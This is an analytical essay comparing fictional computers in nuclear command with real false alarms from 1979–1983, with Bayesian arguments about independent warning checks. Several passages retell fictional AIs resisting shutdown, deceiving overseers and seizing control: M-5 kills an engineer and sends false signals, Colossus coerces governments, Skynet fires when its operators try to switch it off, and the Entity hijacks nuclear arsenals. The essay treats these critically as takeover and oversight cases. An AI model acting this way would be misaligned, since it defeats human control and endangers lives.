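Fifteen years earlier, the *Star Trek* episode "The Ultimate Computer", first broadcast on 8 March 1968, had put a computer in charge of a mock battle. The story takes place on a starship armed with energy beams and torpedoes, and nobody has to decide whether to retaliate against a country, so it is not a nuclear story. It is included here because it shows the machine's error on its own. M-5, the computer of the title, does real harm in an exercise without first misleading any officer about an enemy attack.

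The inventor Richard Daystrom has built the computer M-5 to run a starship with a crew of twenty, and Starfleet, which operates the ships, tests it on Captain Kirk's *Enterprise*. In the opening drill, two other ships approach without notice. *Episode Review of Star Trek* mentions that their commander, Commodore Wesley, keeps the drill safe by announcing that it is a test and that all the ships should set their weapons to minimal power. M-5 wins easily, and Wesley sends his regards to Kirk as "Captain Dunsel", using cadets' slang for a part that serves no purpose.

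M-5 then destroys a robot freighter that threatens nobody. Reactor's detailed retelling, *The Ultimate Computer*, describes how the crew try to switch the machine off, but it surrounds itself with a force field and kills an engineer who tries to cut its power. When the crew try to bypass it, M-5 moves its controls to new circuits and, according to the fan encyclopedia Memory Alpha, keeps sending false signals down the old ones. When four starships arrive for the main exercise, M-5 fires on them at full power, killing 53 people on one ship and everyone aboard another, the *Excalibur*.

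*Star Trek (1966-69)*, a scholarly commentary on computers in the series, attributes M-5's behaviour to a lack of awareness of context and an overly literal reading of the program, and traces both to the human designer. Memory Alpha says that an instinct for self-preservation took over during the drills. The scholarly explanation fits WOPR almost perfectly, but it fits M-5 less well. M-5 had already been through one exercise at low power without hurting anyone, so it could evidently behave as a drill required. Daystrom had also copied the patterns of his own mind into it, and when Kirk challenges it, it replies that it must survive to protect humanity. WOPR never defends itself for any such purpose, so M-5 is closer to the machines in takeover stories.

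The people in the episode make the opposite mistake from the officers at NORAD. The approaching crews expect a game and meet a real attack. Wesley assumes that Kirk is behind it and gets permission to destroy the *Enterprise*. He faces the problem that Schelling raised about accidents, in which the victim has to judge whether anyone meant it. Kirk, unable to send a message, shuts down all the ship's power, correctly gambling that Wesley won't fire on a defenceless target.

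Kirk stops M-5 by telling it to scan the *Excalibur*, whose entire crew it has killed. M-5 shares Daystrom's belief that murder is wrong, concludes that it is guilty of murder and shuts itself down. Such an argument would have had no effect on WOPR, which counts the dead as part of the score.

### Why two matching screens can count as one

How much the officers at NORAD should have believed their screens depends on three quantities: how likely an attack was before the alarm (the prior), how often the system detects a real attack, and how often it raises an alarm when there is no attack. The numbers below are invented to show how these combine.

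Suppose that on any given occasion the chance of an attack is one in a million. The system detects 99 per cent of real attacks, and when there is no attack it gives a false alarm one time in 1,000. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001

The chance that the attack is real is about 0.1 per cent, even though the system appears very accurate. In a billion such occasions there would be 1,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 990. There would also be about a million false alarms, so any given alarm is almost certainly false.

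A second warning system with the same error rates, but independent errors, would confirm about 980 of the 990 real attacks and repeat only about 1,000 of the million false alarms. When both systems report an attack, the chance that it is real is therefore 980 in 1,980, or about 50 per cent. The United States checks infrared satellites against radar for this reason.

All of that gain depends on the screens being independent. If one simulation feeds both, the second shows an alarm whenever the first does, whether or not there is an attack, so it removes none of the million false alarms and the chance stays at 0.1 per cent. Ten more screens fed by the same simulation would not change that chance, though they would look far more convincing than one.

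Real systems are rarely either fully independent or exact copies, and even a small overlap makes two alarms much weaker evidence of an attack. Suppose that one false alarm in ten comes from a fault that affects both systems, while the rest are independent. If both systems give an alarm, the probability of an attack is then only about 1 per cent, rather than 50. Even if the shared fault causes just one false alarm in a hundred, the probability is about 8 per cent. Independent false alarms so rarely coincide that even an uncommon shared fault causes most of the double false alarms.

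The chance of an attack before any alarm sounds matters just as much. In a grave international crisis, that chance might be one in 1,000, and a single alarm would then raise it to about 50 per cent.

| What the officers see | Chance of attack if the prior is 1 in a million | Chance of attack if the prior is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two alarms from the same simulation | 0.1% | 50% |
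| Two alarms, with one false alarm in ten shared | 1% | 91% |
| Two independent alarms | 50% | 99.9% |

Operators do reason roughly this way. Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, told Coda Story about an erroneous preliminary launch command that reached Russian command posts. Only one division's post carried out the procedure. The others decided the command had to be an error because tensions had not been rising beforehand.

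WOPR's simulation undermines this kind of common sense. By the time the first strike appears at NORAD, the officers have spent days watching Soviet bombers and submarines move into position, so an attack seems much less absurd. But WOPR simulated those movements too, so the officers are counting the same source twice, first as evidence of a crisis and then as evidence of an attack. In the table, the simulation moves them from the middle column to the right-hand one before they see the alarm.

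Different sensors would not have helped them much either. Satellites and radars may still send their data through one computer on the way to the screen, and a fault in that computer would make their readings agree. The sources have to be independent all the way from sensor to screen. In 1980, officers outside NORAD had a check of this sort because they could compare raw sensor data with NORAD's processed version, but nobody in the film uses one.

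Falken's argument that the attack makes no sense and the telephone call to the bases both come from outside the machine, so they are better evidence than another screen. The argument brings the prior probability of an attack back down. The call is much stronger evidence, because a base that has just taken a direct hit can't answer the telephone. If Beringer thinks an attack is as likely as not, and allows that one warhead in ten might fail, the chance of a real attack falls to about 9 per cent after one base answers. After three answer, it is about 0.1 per cent, if the failures would be independent. But the evidence from the bases arrives only at the moment of impact, so Beringer has to give up the option to launch on warning to get it.

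### Is the hopeful ending earned?

The ending of *WarGames* mostly works as storytelling because the script prepares for it carefully. David explains early on that Falken built a machine that could learn from its own mistakes. On the island, Falken brings up tic-tac-toe and complains that he never managed to teach the machine futility. Bowes (2012), a film critic, reads the film as a story about growing up, in which David learns that being able to break into a computer is no reason to do it. On this reading, the machine, which is named after a dead child, grows up alongside him.

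The film's logic is weaker. Two good players who draw at tic-tac-toe lose nothing and might as well play again, but both sides in a nuclear war with no winner lose almost everything. The film gives the winner as "none" in both cases. If WOPR scored one point for a victory and zero for anything else, war and peace would both score zero, and it would have no reason to prefer peace. It can conclude that the best move is not to play only if it also counts destruction as a loss.

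WOPR's score may well include deaths, since McKittrick's staff say that it counts the dead. But the result depends on how its programmers weighed those deaths. Mandel connects the film with the debate over a directive that President Carter signed in 1980, which critics took to mean that the United States could fight a nuclear war and win. A character complains that people in the war room believe in "acceptable losses". Programmers who shared that belief might have written it into the score. WOPR could then have found a plan, perhaps a first strike, in which one side came out ahead, and the same learning process would have led to a launch.

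WOPR also never learns that the war would have been real. Mandel points out that its last line, an offer to play chess, comes from its programming and is no sign of intelligence. WOPR made the same offer before David chose the war. It gives up because this game can't be won, and it still can't answer David's question about the difference between a game and the real thing. Beringer's decision is the more convincing half of the ending because he distrusted a screen full of missiles, waited, and heard from a base that should have been destroyed.

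## Have real exercises and faults been mistaken for attacks?

On 9 November 1979, less than four years before *WarGames* opened, screens at the real NORAD falsely showed a large Soviet attack. In the early summer of 1980, a faulty component caused more false alarms. In the autumn of 1983, Soviet officers had to interpret an error in their own warning system and then a NATO exercise. None of these cases led to an order to launch. How close they came is harder to say, partly because some of the best-known details are wrong.

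### A test scenario on the live display

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos for President Carter, is the fullest account from the time. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, wrote the main memo. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, and his aide William Odom passed it on. Brown wrote that a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's missile warning display, and that the computers automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as they would a real warning. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The National Security Archive gives a total of 1,400 ballistic missiles, which is compatible with Brown's figure if the others were land-based.

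NORAD's staff couldn't tell at once that the attack wasn't real, so they began the procedures for responding to a mass raid. An officer at the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that brings in the president. Ten fighters took off, along with the airborne command post, a converted airliner from which a president would direct a nuclear war. According to the National Security Archive, the command post left without the president or the defense secretary. The State Department's *Soviets and the False Missile Alert* (1979), a cable to NATO allies, reports that the fighters carried no nuclear weapons and that commanders recalled them within minutes.

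Officers exposed the mistake by comparing the display with the sensors. Within a minute, staff at SAC and the Pentagon, who received some sensor data directly, had noticed features that a real mass attack couldn't have had. The infrared satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars were working too, and they had found none of the 200 submarine missiles. Brown wrote that officers settled the matter less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. (A National Security Archive headline has NORAD concluding after eight minutes that an attack *was* under way, but it has almost certainly lost the word "no".)

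A formal verdict in six to eight minutes is quick for missiles from Russian soil, but missiles from submarines near the coast could already have landed by then. Officers' doubts in the first minute therefore mattered more than the verdict.

Later accounts make the American reaction sound more warlike. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) says that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews headed for their planes. But Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. The State Department told the allies the same. The government had an interest in sounding calm, but Brown was writing secretly to a president who could check, and he admitted other mistakes. Bomber crews did go to their planes in June 1980, so later writers may have merged the two alarms.

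### The wrong tape

Newspapers reported that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape by mistake, and Wright repeats this version. The National Security Archive calls it a distortion. NORAD was testing its new 427M computer system with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and nobody could explain how the simulation reached the regular warning display. There may well have been a tape, since the State Department described the data as part of a recorded test scenario, but the popular version wrongly gives a definite explanation of how the data reached the display.

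In March 1980, General Hartinger, the head of NORAD, sent the Air Force the results of a four-month investigation. In his letter, which the National Security Archive has published, he wrote that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure of a device called the Message Generator Recorder, even in a final test that February. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

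In *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, an article on a US Space Force website, Smith writes that the test called for an offline backup system but the testers ran it on the operational one. That may be what happened, but Hartinger's investigators couldn't establish it. Smith also writes that commanders notified the president, which doesn't fit Brown's report.

The documents suggest that the false alarm happened because NORAD was testing software on the same computers that ran the live warning system. This is a less convenient explanation than the "wrong tape", which supplies a culprit and an easy remedy. NORAD officials had already asked for a separate test computer, but the Air Force had refused for lack of funds, and the money became available only after the alarm. The GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, puts the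 cost of a separate test site at $16 million.

Before that site was ready, test data got into the live system twice more. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March 1980, the computer at a new radar station treated a simulated target as real. The next day, during a test, a wrongly set switch caused a satellite ground station in Australia to send out test data as real.

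This time the mistake on the second day caused no confusion, because all the participants had received 72 hours' notice of the test, warning lights showed that it was under way, and the command posts had an open voice line. A real system in 1979 had the kind of careless design that *WarGames* depends on, but by March 1980 NORAD had partly remedied the problem simply by telling everyone about tests beforehand.

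### Twos in place of zeros

A faulty integrated circuit, not a test scenario, caused the alarms of mid-1980. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The circuit, which cost 46 cents, began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, describes three incidents involving the same fault. On 28 May, the fault caused a Strategic Air Command display to falsely show 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act.

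On 3 June, at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and the number quickly rose to 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of any launch. Within two minutes SAC had nevertheless ordered its bomber crews to board their planes and start the engines. Twelve minutes after the first alarm, the Pentagon's display also showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

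According to Hart and Goldwater, officers did not believe the warnings because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not match any pattern an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. NORAD's own warning screen stayed clear throughout because its data bypassed the faulty device.

Random errors are easier to recognise than a good simulation. The 1979 test scenario contained a coherent attack because programmers had designed it to, and every command post saw the same one. In 1980 the displays at SAC and NORAD did not match, so a telephone call was enough to raise serious doubt.

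On 3 June, the Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference, which Hart and Goldwater describe as a way of ending the incident and making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also set off precautions, so Pacific Command prepared its airborne command post for take-off. The plane took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no attack.

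NORAD then ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault. The fault came back on the afternoon of 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Technicians had changed a program to catch the error, but the change didn't work in time. NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. It also replaced the line-check message with one that had no spaces for missile numbers, and added a display so its staff could see, for the first time, what it was sending to others.

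Investigators blamed the 46-cent chip, but they never had complete proof. In July Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. The National Security Archive reports that Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside that sentence.

### The night Odom woke Brzezinski

The most famous story about these alarms comes from Robert Gates, later head of the CIA and defense secretary. He heard it from Brzezinski and published it in a 1996 memoir. Odom telephoned Brzezinski at three in the morning and said that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski asked for confirmation and wanted to know that SAC was launching its planes. Odom called again and said there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski let his wife sleep because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before he planned to telephone the president, Odom called a third time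 to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

In 2012 the National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979, as did Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), an early version of an essay by Daryl Kimball. Kimball's revised version, *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), moved the call to 3 June 1980 because of newly declassified documents, but still attributed it to what caused the 1979 alarm, a simulated attack run on the live system. The journalist Eric Schlosser, quoted by Boing Boing (2016), also dates the call to 3 June and gives the number of missiles as 220.

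The June alarm fits Gates's account much better than the November one. It began just before half past two in the morning and lasted 32 minutes, long enough for three telephone calls, while the November alarm was over in six to eight minutes. Gates's figures of 250 and 2,200 resemble the 220 and 2,020 on the June displays, and SAC's crews were starting their engines that night. Odom also listened to the conference call of 3 June, and the National Security Archive quotes his comment on it: "I monitored the call last night – eerie".

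The main evidence for November is Gates's remark that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer. He was retelling another man's memory years later, and either of them could have combined two alarms seven months apart. A third date is possible in principle, because the Pentagon telephoned Odom at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979 about a missile off Oregon. But Odom told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the duty officer had considered adding Brzezinski to the call and decided against it when no second radar confirmed the track.

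None of these documents records Odom's calls to Brzezinski, so the date of 3 June 1980 is only an inference, though a strong one. If it is correct, the alarm that came closest to reaching Carter was caused by a broken chip, and the November alarm, which most resembles *WarGames*, did not get nearly as close to him. It would also mean that the officials in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), a press report from the time, were probably telling the truth when they said that nobody had notified top officials in November.

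### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983 a newly installed Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched a small salvo of missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge that night. According to Kimball, Petrov later said he had broken standard procedure by refusing to pass the alert to Moscow, because people who start a war "don't start it with only five missiles".

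Falken makes the same sort of argument in *WarGames*, and its strength depends on what the screen shows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real American first strike would appear as only five missiles one time in 100, while a faulty system would show so few half the time. Seeing five missiles would then divide the odds of an attack, relative to a fault, by 50. If the alarm alone implied a 50 per cent chance of attack during a crisis, Petrov's reasoning would lower it to about 2 per cent.

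Petrov was right, but a system can't rely on its errors looking implausible. His reasoning would have failed in 1979, when the display at NORAD showed the kind of massive attack that officers expected. It could also fail against an enemy who used a few missiles to kill the leadership before a larger attack.

The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) goes too far in saying that only a doubting officer, Petrov, stopped a Soviet retaliation. Petrov had to decide whether to pass on a warning. If he had, other people would still have had to believe it and order a launch, and nobody knows what they would have decided. He stopped a false alarm early in the chain of command, in a year when his superiors had unusual reasons to believe it.

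### Able Archer 83

Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which commanders practised moving from conventional to nuclear war. Soviet commanders may have feared that the exercise was cover for an attack, even though nothing had malfunctioned.

There is good evidence that some Soviet forces took the possibility of an attack seriously. *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, by Jones and Hoffman, describes American intelligence records indicating that Soviet commanders in East Germany put fighter-bombers loaded with nuclear bombs on 24-hour alert. The records refer to "preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons". An American intelligence review concluded that the United States may have inadvertently placed relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" in 1983. *WarGames for real* (2015) adds that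 a KGB computer program had been adding to Soviet fears of American intentions, but its evidence is weaker than the declassified records.

Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the CIA's early reports on the war scare, argues that hindsight makes it easy to criticise the agency. According to *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* (2015), he considers it a great exaggeration to say that the world moved closer to actual conflict. Ermarth was defending his own work, but others are sceptical too. The National Security Archive notes that some people doubt there was a genuine Soviet war scare and think the Soviet Union was feigning alarm to put pressure on the West. Jones (2013), in *The 1983 War Scare*, a collection of documents, contrasts phrases such as "huffing and puffing" with "a real worry" about war by miscalculation, and concludes that the sources suggest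 both.

The dispute is about how to interpret an alert. Loading bombs onto aircraft shows that commanders were preparing for the possibility of war, but not that leaders in Moscow believed an attack was coming, let alone that they were about to strike first. SAC also started its bombers' engines in June 1980 while its officers doubted the warning, a step that Hart and Goldwater called prudent. To establish that Able Archer nearly caused a war, historians would need evidence that Soviet leaders were seriously considering a launch. The alert in East Germany supports the more limited claim that fear of an attack affected what some nuclear forces did.

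Even a precaution can be dangerous if the other side sees it. In 1980 journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might detect an American alert caused by a false alarm and start their own. An unnamed official would say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. An exercise can also cause an alert, even when no machine is at fault. In March 1980 four Soviet missiles flew from the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. According to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), the possible path of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, so American officers convened a threat assessment conference.

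### Were the human safeguards good enough?

After the June alarms, Harold Brown's private and public arguments differed in tone. On 7 June he told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was "very serious". He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one. Six days later, in *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) suggested that officials tell the public that automated warning would sometimes mislead, that "human safeguards" would catch every false alarm, and that there was "no chance" of any irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data.

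Brown could point out that in every American case officers had found the error within minutes and nobody had moved beyond precautions. But that record is not enough to support "no chance". Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences held over possible threats. If each had carried a 2 per cent risk of a disastrous mistake, there would still have been about a one in 20 chance of getting through all of them without a disaster (0.98¹⁴⁷ ≈ 0.05). The true risk was surely far lower, because most of these cases were easy and several further checks stood between a conference and a launch. But the evidence for that lower risk is the design of the system, which Brown's critics questioned.

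Scott Sagan, as the National Security Archive summarises him, treats the alarms as "normal accidents", which are to be expected in any complex system. He thinks they exposed deeper problems in the design of parts of the military's command system, and that officials avoided this conclusion by blaming cheap chips or people with the wrong tape. The record supports him on several points. The Air Force had refused to pay for separate test equipment before November 1979, and the first repair in June 1980 failed within days. Officials could also be complacent. When the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained about the 1979 alarm, Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the message as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, disagreed, writing in a memo published by the National Security Archive that false alerts were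 not rare and that the "complacency" about them disturbed him.

Besides the danger of a false alarm in a crisis, Sagan points out that one could have coincided with a Soviet missile test. Brown put Soviet test launches at about 50 to 60 a year. If they came at random, the chance that one would begin during a particular half-hour alarm was about 0.3 per cent, so with three such alarms a year it would happen roughly once a century. A false alarm during a crisis is a much more serious problem because a crisis can last for weeks.

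Bruce Blair argues that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when the option to launch under attack became part of American war plans. Earlier plans had relied more on confirming that an attack was in progress or had already happened, which takes time. Blair also reports that warning failures continued after 1980 without triggering alert measures, which suggests that Brown's reforms did some good.

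The phrase "human safeguards" overstates people's role. American officers judged well because they could see sensor data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. Petrov had to rely mostly on what seemed plausible. At least one false warning got further. In January 1995 a weather rocket launched off Norway looked like the start of an American attack on Russian radar screens, and President Boris Yeltsin reported that he had activated his mobile nuclear command system. Brown was right that people stopped the American alarms, but Sagan has the better argument about what they needed in order to do it.

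None of these warning systems had the authority to launch missiles. In June 1980 a State Department official compared the NORAD computer to a burglar alarm, with no direct role in decisions to retaliate (Bartholomew, 1980, *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*). Petrov's system likewise reported to officers, and even the Soviet Perimeter system kept a human involved in the launch process. The real alarms therefore resemble the part of *WarGames* in which officers believe a false attack is real, but not the part in which the computer tries to fire the missiles.

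| Event | Source of error | Independent check | Time available | Who stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WarGames* (fiction) | Simulation on the live display | Telephone call to bases that the missiles should have hit | Minutes; the answer came only at the moment of impact | General Beringer, by waiting |
| 9 November 1979 | Test scenario on the live display | Satellites and radars showed no attack | Minutes, for missiles from submarines; officers needed six to eight | Officers at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon |
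| 3 and 6 June 1980 | Faulty chip put twos in place of zeros | Sensors and NORAD's own screen were clear | Minutes; officers doubted the data almost at once, but the 3 June alert lasted about half an hour | Duty officers, with NORAD's assessment |
| 26 September 1983 | Error in a new Soviet warning system | None in Petrov's brief account; he judged that five missiles made no sense | Less than the half hour of a missile's flight | Petrov |
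| Able Archer, November 1983 | Soviet suspicion of a real NATO exercise | Disputed; no single check settled the matter | Days | Nobody in particular; the exercise ended and no attack came |

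## Why do the characters hand the decision to a machine?

The computers behind the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could frighten officers but couldn't launch missiles. In fiction, governments often give a machine the authority to launch, usually for a reason that a sensible official could defend. In *WarGames*, the government does so because 22 per cent of missile crews fail to launch. Other stories start from other weaknesses in human command, some of them real.

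### A threat that nobody can take back

Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) begins much like *Red Alert*, the novel it is based on. An American general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union, and the president tries to help the Soviets stop them. The Soviet ambassador reveals that his country has built a Doomsday Machine, a set of buried bombs that would cover the earth in deadly fallout. Computers will set it off if a nuclear weapon explodes on Soviet soil, or if anyone tries to disarm it. The ambassador says his government built it because it cost far less than the arms race and because they feared the Americans were building one too.

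Automatic retaliation addresses a problem with deterrence. Once an attack has happened, the threat to retaliate has failed, and carrying it out would kill millions of people without saving anyone at home. An attacker might therefore hope that the surviving leaders would hold back. A machine that retaliates regardless of what anyone wants removes that hope. The president's adviser, Dr. Strangelove, admires the device for this reason.

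Let *G* be what an attacker expects to gain, *L* what it would lose to retaliation, and *c* its estimate of the chance of retaliation. The attacker expects a net loss if *cL* is greater than *G*. Handing the decision to a machine raises *c* to 1, but if *L* is 100 times *G*, any *c* above 1 per cent already deters a calculating attacker. Certainty adds much only when the attacker believes that a first strike would almost certainly prevent retaliation.

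Against this gain stands the risk that the machine goes off when no government has chosen to attack. Call the yearly chance of that *f*. Let the yearly chance of a deliberate attack be *a* without the machine and *b* with it, and suppose that war with the machine is *k* times as bad as war without it. Building it makes sense only if

*a* > *k*(*b* + *f*)

With invented values of 1 per cent for *a*, 0.1 per cent for *b* and 2 for *k*, *f* must stay below 0.4 per cent a year. If the builders keep the machine secret, the enemy has no new reason to hold back, so *b* equals *a*. The condition then fails even if *f* is zero, because *k* is at least 1.

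In *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviets have built a doomsday machine but kept it secret, because their leader likes surprises and was saving the announcement for the following Monday. Strangelove complains, in a speech that Slate quotes, that the "whole point" is lost "if you keep it a secret". Slate concludes that a secret doomsday machine can retaliate but can't deter an attack.

Announcing the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* might not have saved anyone, although keeping it secret is the Soviets' famous mistake. The general who starts the war has a delusion about fluoridated water and may not have been open to deterrence. When the last bomber, its radio damaged, reaches a target, both governments know that the attack is a mistake and neither wants a war. In *Red Alert* the two leaders could still bargain at that stage. Schelling argued that an accident leads to war only if somebody then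 decides on war. In *Dr. Strangelove* the Soviets made that decision when they switched on the machine, because the automatic response that makes their threat credible also prevents them from forgiving an accident.

### A commander without nerves

D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), which Joseph Sargent filmed in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, gives a different reason for delegating the decision. A president may be ill, exhausted, furious or badly advised when the decision has to be made, whereas a computer has no temper and can be sealed inside a mountain, where no spy or rebellious general can reach it. The novel's president is glad to be rid of the burden when he gives Colossus irreversible control of the country's nuclear weapons, though the computer's designer, Charles Forbin, is less sure about the decision.

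Colossus makes no factual mistake. It quickly detects a Soviet counterpart called Guardian, whose existence the Soviets then confirm. The two computers ask to be connected and begin exchanging mathematics that their makers can't follow. When both governments cut the link, each computer fires a missile at the other's country and refuses to intercept the incoming one until the governments restore it. In the film, they give way too late to save a Siberian town. Forbin's colleagues try to disarm the missiles secretly during maintenance, but Colossus notices and detonates warheads as punishment. It then takes control of the world, explaining that it is preventing war.

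Colossus was built to prevent war. Calm and logic affect how well a machine pursues its purpose, but they don't make the purpose a good one, and Forbin's team defined it too narrowly. They could have corrected this if the sealed mountain that protects Colossus from enemies didn't also keep them out. Better sensors would not have helped, since nobody in the story mistakes a false alarm for an attack.

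The story also treats emotion only as a source of error. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) describes a Soviet exercise in 1972. After a briefing that put Soviet deaths in a nuclear war at 80 million, officers asked Leonid Brezhnev to push a button. According to a general who was there, Brezhnev "trembled" and asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise. Fear can lead to bad decisions, but it made Brezhnev check whether the situation was real, which WOPR never does in *WarGames*.

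But Jones leaves the argument open. Colossus tells Forbin that people will come to love it. Forbin answers "Never!", and the novel ends with the same word as a question, "Never?"

### Too complex for people, or too important

In Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the Cold War becomes a world war so complicated that the Americans, Russians and Chinese each build a vast computer to manage it. The builders keep adding parts until one machine becomes conscious and absorbs the others. It calls itself AM and kills everyone except five people, whom it tortures for more than a century because it hates humanity.

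Ellison's governments have a plausible reason to build AM. Burr and Savranskaya report that the American nuclear war plan in force when Ellison wrote allowed as many as 4,000 different courses of action, more than any president could compare in a few minutes. That is an argument for decision support software, which would narrow the options to a handful and explain the differences. Ellison's governments go further and, as in *Limbo*, people start the war and the machines take over running it. But people who can't follow a war because it is too complex can't check what the computer is doing with it either. The story doesn't explain AM's awakening and is mostly about what follows, so it is weak evidence about how such a system might fail.

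In Osamu Tezuka's manga *Phoenix: Future*, from the same period, people hand over more than military decisions. In the year 3404 the last human beings live in five underground cities, and in each one a computer makes the important decisions. People have given up governing because they believe the computers judge better. The computers of two cities, Yamato and Lengud, go to war because neither can accept that the other's conclusion might be right. All five cities are destroyed, including the three that had no part in the dispute.

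Even if each computer judges better than any person, good judgement can't settle what Yamato should give up for Lengud's sake, though it can settle a dispute over facts if both sides share their evidence. Two excellent strategists serving different cities may each correctly conclude that the other is a threat. Human governments have the same problem, but their leaders usually know that they might be wrong, and they can back down to save their own lives. Tezuka's citizens have removed both safeguards by treating the computers as infallible.

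### Speed and a clean record

In *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet is little more than a military defence computer network that decided to exterminate humanity. *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) explains how it got the power to do so. The company Cyberdyne supplies computers that let American stealth bombers fly without crews, and the bombers build up a perfect operational record. Congress then funds Skynet and removes human decisions from strategic defence. Skynet learns quickly and becomes self-aware. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, it fires missiles at Russia.

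People normally come to trust machines that have a good record, and for aircraft this is reasonable, within limits. After *n* flights without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95 per cent confidence), so 3,000 perfect flights are compatible with one failure in 1,000. The larger error is to assume that a good record in one job applies to a different one. The bombers' flights tested navigation and control, but couldn't test what the computer would do when its operators tried to shut it down. No country can establish a computer's reliability in nuclear war through repeated trials.

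Skynet attacks Russia because the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies in America. The Russians are right that missiles are coming, but they would be wrong to conclude that the American government has decided on war. The Soviet leaders in *Fail-Safe* face the same problem, but there the American president explains the attack to them by telephone.

In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), a computer virus is crippling military networks, and a reluctant general gives Skynet control so that it can destroy the virus. He delegates because he thinks he has no time to find out what is attacking him, and the virus turns out to be Skynet itself. His mistake brings the film closer to a story about misreading an attack.

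### Retaliation without hesitation

The game *Metal Gear Solid: Peace Walker* (2010), by the Japanese designer Hideo Kojima, returns to Strangelove's argument and names one of its scientists after him. The story is set in 1974, when a CIA officer named Hot Coldman has built a walking nuclear launcher, Peace Walker, in Central America. He believes that deterrence is a bluff because no human being could be trusted to answer a nuclear attack, knowing that retaliation might destroy humanity. Peace Walker will retaliate without hesitating.

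Near the end, false data showing a Soviet attack reaches NORAD. The officers there believe it and prepare a real strike. The hero, Snake, tells them over the radio that there is no attack, but he can't stop the preparations. The false data stops when Peace Walker, a machine with an artificial mind modelled on Snake's dead mentor, walks into a lake and sinks.

Coldman is wrong about both people and machines. The people he expected to hesitate are ready to retaliate on false evidence, while the machine destroys itself to prevent a war. The machine's sacrifice depends on a sentimental coincidence, because an ordinary computer would have had no mentor's conscience to copy. The officers' readiness to retaliate is a much stronger point against him. Coldman worries about officers who know an attack is real and won't respond, but the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 showed the opposite danger, that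 officers might retaliate when there was no attack. Removing human hesitation would make that danger worse. Deterrence also doesn't need the certainty he wants, since even a modest fear of retaliation is enough to deter an attacker who stands to lose everything.

### When nobody hands it over

In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), an artificial intelligence called the Entity breaks into the nuclear arsenals of one country after another and plans to use them. The American president's advisers urge her to strike the other nuclear powers before the Entity gains control of American missiles too. They even urge her to sacrifice an American city as a sign of good faith, a bargain that recalls *Fail-Safe*. She refuses and takes the American weapons offline.

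*The Final Reckoning* is a takeover story, so better evidence would not end the danger as it would in a misreading story. In *WarGames*, a truthful telephone report from a base in Maine is enough to stop the generals at NORAD. The president in *The Final Reckoning* already knows that the Entity intends to fire, and more accurate warning would only confirm it. She needs to deny the machine access to the weapons by securing or disconnecting them.

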